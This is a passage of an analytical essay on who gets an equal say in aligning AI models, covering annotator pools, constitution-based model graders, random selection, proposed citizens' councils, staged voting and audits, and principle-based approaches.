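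There are good reasons to let someone overrule a pool. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable large-scale manipulation, a danger that people can't see when they compare four answers to one prompt. The potential victims may also be outside the pool. These reasons support independent review, but OpenAI reviewed the proposals itself and has a commercial interest in the product. In Anthropic's survey, 15 percent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts.

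The survey let respondents choose from 17 hopes and 20 harms that Anthropic had listed. Anthropic presents it as a way of understanding the public, not as a vote. A later consultation was much narrower. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's current constitution, among them a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the document doesn't flow "from the governed".

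Developers also influence the agenda through the answers they offer. A religious person who receives four secular answers can rank them but can't ask for a different one. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers with different values, then compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's value scores, because nearly all of them favoured secular values and self-expression. Only 15 percent of sets of four ordinary answers included one with traditional values. When the researchers told a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent.

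### When a model grades the answers

Developers increasingly replace some human comparisons with a model's judgments. Under Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model decides which of two answers better follows a written principle. The reward model learns from these judgments. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) mentions the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service among the sources for Anthropic's 2023 principles.

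Suppose such a model grades a million pairs. If each judgment counts as one comparison, the profile contains a single annotator with a labelling share of 100 percent. Anonymity holds trivially because there is no other annotator to swap with. A developer could run the grader ten times and take the majority, but ten agreeing runs would not be unanimity among ten people.

One could say that the people who count in grading are those who wrote the constitution. If so, a company that writes the constitution alone has all the power, and if a thousand members of the public help write it, they have some. Their representation is at best indirect, since somebody still has to interpret the principles. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different readers could rank the same answers differently under this rule.

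In 2025, OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with those of participants. The company acknowledged that it had trained this model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model applied the document. The people who supplied that earlier data might therefore have more influence on the model's rankings than the participants in the new study.

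In OpenAI's study, participants agreed with the rankings of the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, about 80 percent of the time on average. That average can hide a minority that usually disagrees. If 90 percent of people agreed with the grader 85 percent of the time and the other 10 percent agreed only 35 percent of the time, the average would also be 80 percent. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

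Even a carefully written constitution doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. At the event that the Harvard Gazette covered, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic said he wouldn't claim that Claude always follows its constitution. People could have an equal say over every sentence of it and still lack reliable control over what the model does.

### Equal chances of selection

A defender of the axioms can point out that they were always conditional. May began with n people and asked how to combine their preferences. The results of Wojtowicz and colleagues on lotteries and welfare floors also take the people and their ordinary weights as given. A theorem isn't wrong because it leaves open whom to ask. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, a workshop paper, treats aggregation as one of five dimensions of the problem, along with the criteria, origin, measurement and legitimacy of the values.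 On this view, the mistake is to infer from a property of aggregation alone that people are equals.

A stronger reply extends the axioms to the whole population through random selection. Suppose a developer draws n of the town's N adults so that every possible pool of that size is equally likely. The chance that an answer x wins is

(number of pools of size n that choose x) / (number of pools of size n).

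If two people in the town swap preferences, every pool that contained only one of them corresponds to a pool that contains only the other, so the number of pools that choose x stays the same. The whole procedure, including recruitment, is therefore anonymous over the town, although the people who end up in the pool have more influence than everyone else. The procedure also preserves neutrality and Pareto.

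Random selection also makes a misleading pool unlikely. With 11 people drawn from the town, the landlord's answer has about an 8 percent chance of winning, and with 101, the chance is below one in 10,000. Once a developer has chosen a population, random selection prevents them from picking convenient members, though it doesn't settle whether the town is the right population.

An equal chance of being invited doesn't guarantee an equal chance of being counted, because people can refuse. Suppose the developer invites every adult in the town, but only 10 percent of those who prefer the tenant's answer accept, compared with 30 percent of those who prefer the landlord's. The pool then contains 70 people who prefer the tenant's answer and 90 who prefer the landlord's, so the landlord's answer wins. Paying people, translating the material and offering convenient times can reduce the gap in acceptance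 rates.

Survey researchers also use weights to correct for unequal chances of being sampled. Anthropic's survey had 232 respondents in Alaska and 1,902 in New York, so an Alaskan was about three times as likely as a New Yorker to be in the sample. The company weighted the answers to match the census. If an Alaskan and a New Yorker with different weights swap answers, the weighted result can change, which violates anonymity within the sample. Without the weights, however, Alaskans would have too much influence on an estimate of national opinion, so giving everyone in the population equal standing can require violating anonymity within the sample.

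Some recent proposals would select participants at random. For example, Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions, and a developer would have to adopt one to win certain federal contracts. The council would have much more power than participants had in any of the exercises above. It would also better meet Dahl's standard of understanding if the briefing is balanced, which is uncertain because experts from government and industry would write it.

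The council would only choose among constitutions, not draft them. AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions, and a government centre would screen the proposals. Frazier would let later councils amend the constitutions, which partly returns control of the agenda to the members. But 100 people are too few to guarantee that every small group has a member. With simple random selection, a group that makes up 1 percent of the country has a 37 percent chance of having nobody on the council.

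A council of Americans also leaves out non-Americans who use American models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls instead for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would fit the all-affected principle much better, but it would be harder to organise because no single register lists the world's adults and no single authority could make developers follow the assembly's decisions.

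### Votes at every stage and audits of the axioms

Another reply is to let people vote on the earlier choices too. Bachmann and colleagues propose collective decisions throughout development, starting with whether to build a system for a given use. Each stage would need a suitable voting method. To write a constitution, for example, people could use multi-winner voting, which selects a set of principles rather than just one and can be designed to represent groups in proportion to their size.

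Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median to set a numerical limit. Suppose five people propose maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percent for a system that filters job applications. If the last person exaggerates and proposes 100 percent, the median stays at 3 percent, whereas the average rises from 6.2 to 22.2 percent. For choices about a model's architecture, they suggest letting the public rule out undesirable options without making the final technical choice.

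This would give people much more control of the agenda than a vote on finished answers, but it would still leave open who gets to vote. Bachmann and colleagues intend "stakeholders" to include everyone affected, but acknowledge that they haven't specified who these people are in a particular case. If people vote on that too, somebody has to decide who may take part in that vote, so at some point the answer has to come from an argument about who has a claim to be heard.

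They also suggest that audits include counts of axiom violations, like their count for participation. To test Pareto, an auditor could take the system's answer, sample alternatives and count how often everyone would prefer one of them. A sample that misses the better answers would make the system look more efficient than it is, so stakeholders could suggest alternatives themselves. Publishing the counts would let outsiders check a claim that developers now make about themselves.

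The result of an audit still depends on which list of people the auditor uses. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of proportionality under which a group with x percent of the stakeholders should influence at least x percent of the decisions. People who prefer the tenant's answer make up 70 percent of the town, 90 percent of the website's pool and 20 percent of the fair's. An auditor who used the fair's list could report that a system meets the standard for this group when it follows their preference in only 20 percent of decisions.

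An auditor could also measure this dependence directly by keeping the rule fixed, recruiting several pools in different ways and recording how often the preferred answer changes. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which is enough for a limited version of this test. Frequent changes would show that recruitment matters more than the choice of voting rule for those prompts. If the answer rarely changed, recruitment might matter little, or all the pools might have left out the same people.

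### Justifiable principles and negotiated standards

Some philosophers would begin with principles instead of people's preferences. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process, because developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different views about what is valuable. They think that neither aligning a system with its user's intentions nor telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless provides this kind of justification.

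This gives people outside the pool a complaint that doesn't depend on their numbers. If an answer about carpets hides tenants' legal rights, tenants can object that no fair process would produce a principle permitting it, even if all ten annotators at the property fair preferred the answer. The approach also explains what is wrong with excluding the former partner from a decision about tracking. It helps less with ordinary disagreements about tone or length, where several principles might be equally justifiable and the developer still has to choose one.

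It also needs an account of the process. If real people take part, someone has to select them and set the agenda, and Dahl's criteria apply again to those choices. If the process is only a thought experiment, no one has to be recruited, but the developer or a philosopher has to judge what other people could accept, and the people who are easiest to overlook in recruitment are also easy to misjudge.

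*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a further objection to preferences. A preference between two answers doesn't reveal the values behind it, and some values may be impossible to compare on a single scale. The paper proposes that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. A tutor, for instance, should help students learn even when they would rather have a finished essay. Annotators could then judge whether an answer is good tutoring, and a student's wish to avoid work would carry little weight.

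This makes some instructions to annotators easier to defend. When annotators apply an agreed standard, it can be reasonable to screen them for accuracy or give more weight to experienced teachers, although both practices would be suspect if the marks were votes. The equality that matters is then among the people negotiating the standard. For the tutor, students, parents, teachers and future employers all have a stake, and they may disagree about whether a tutor should ever write an essay. A student with an exam next week has less bargaining power than a company or ministry that can send skilled negotiators and wait for a better offer.
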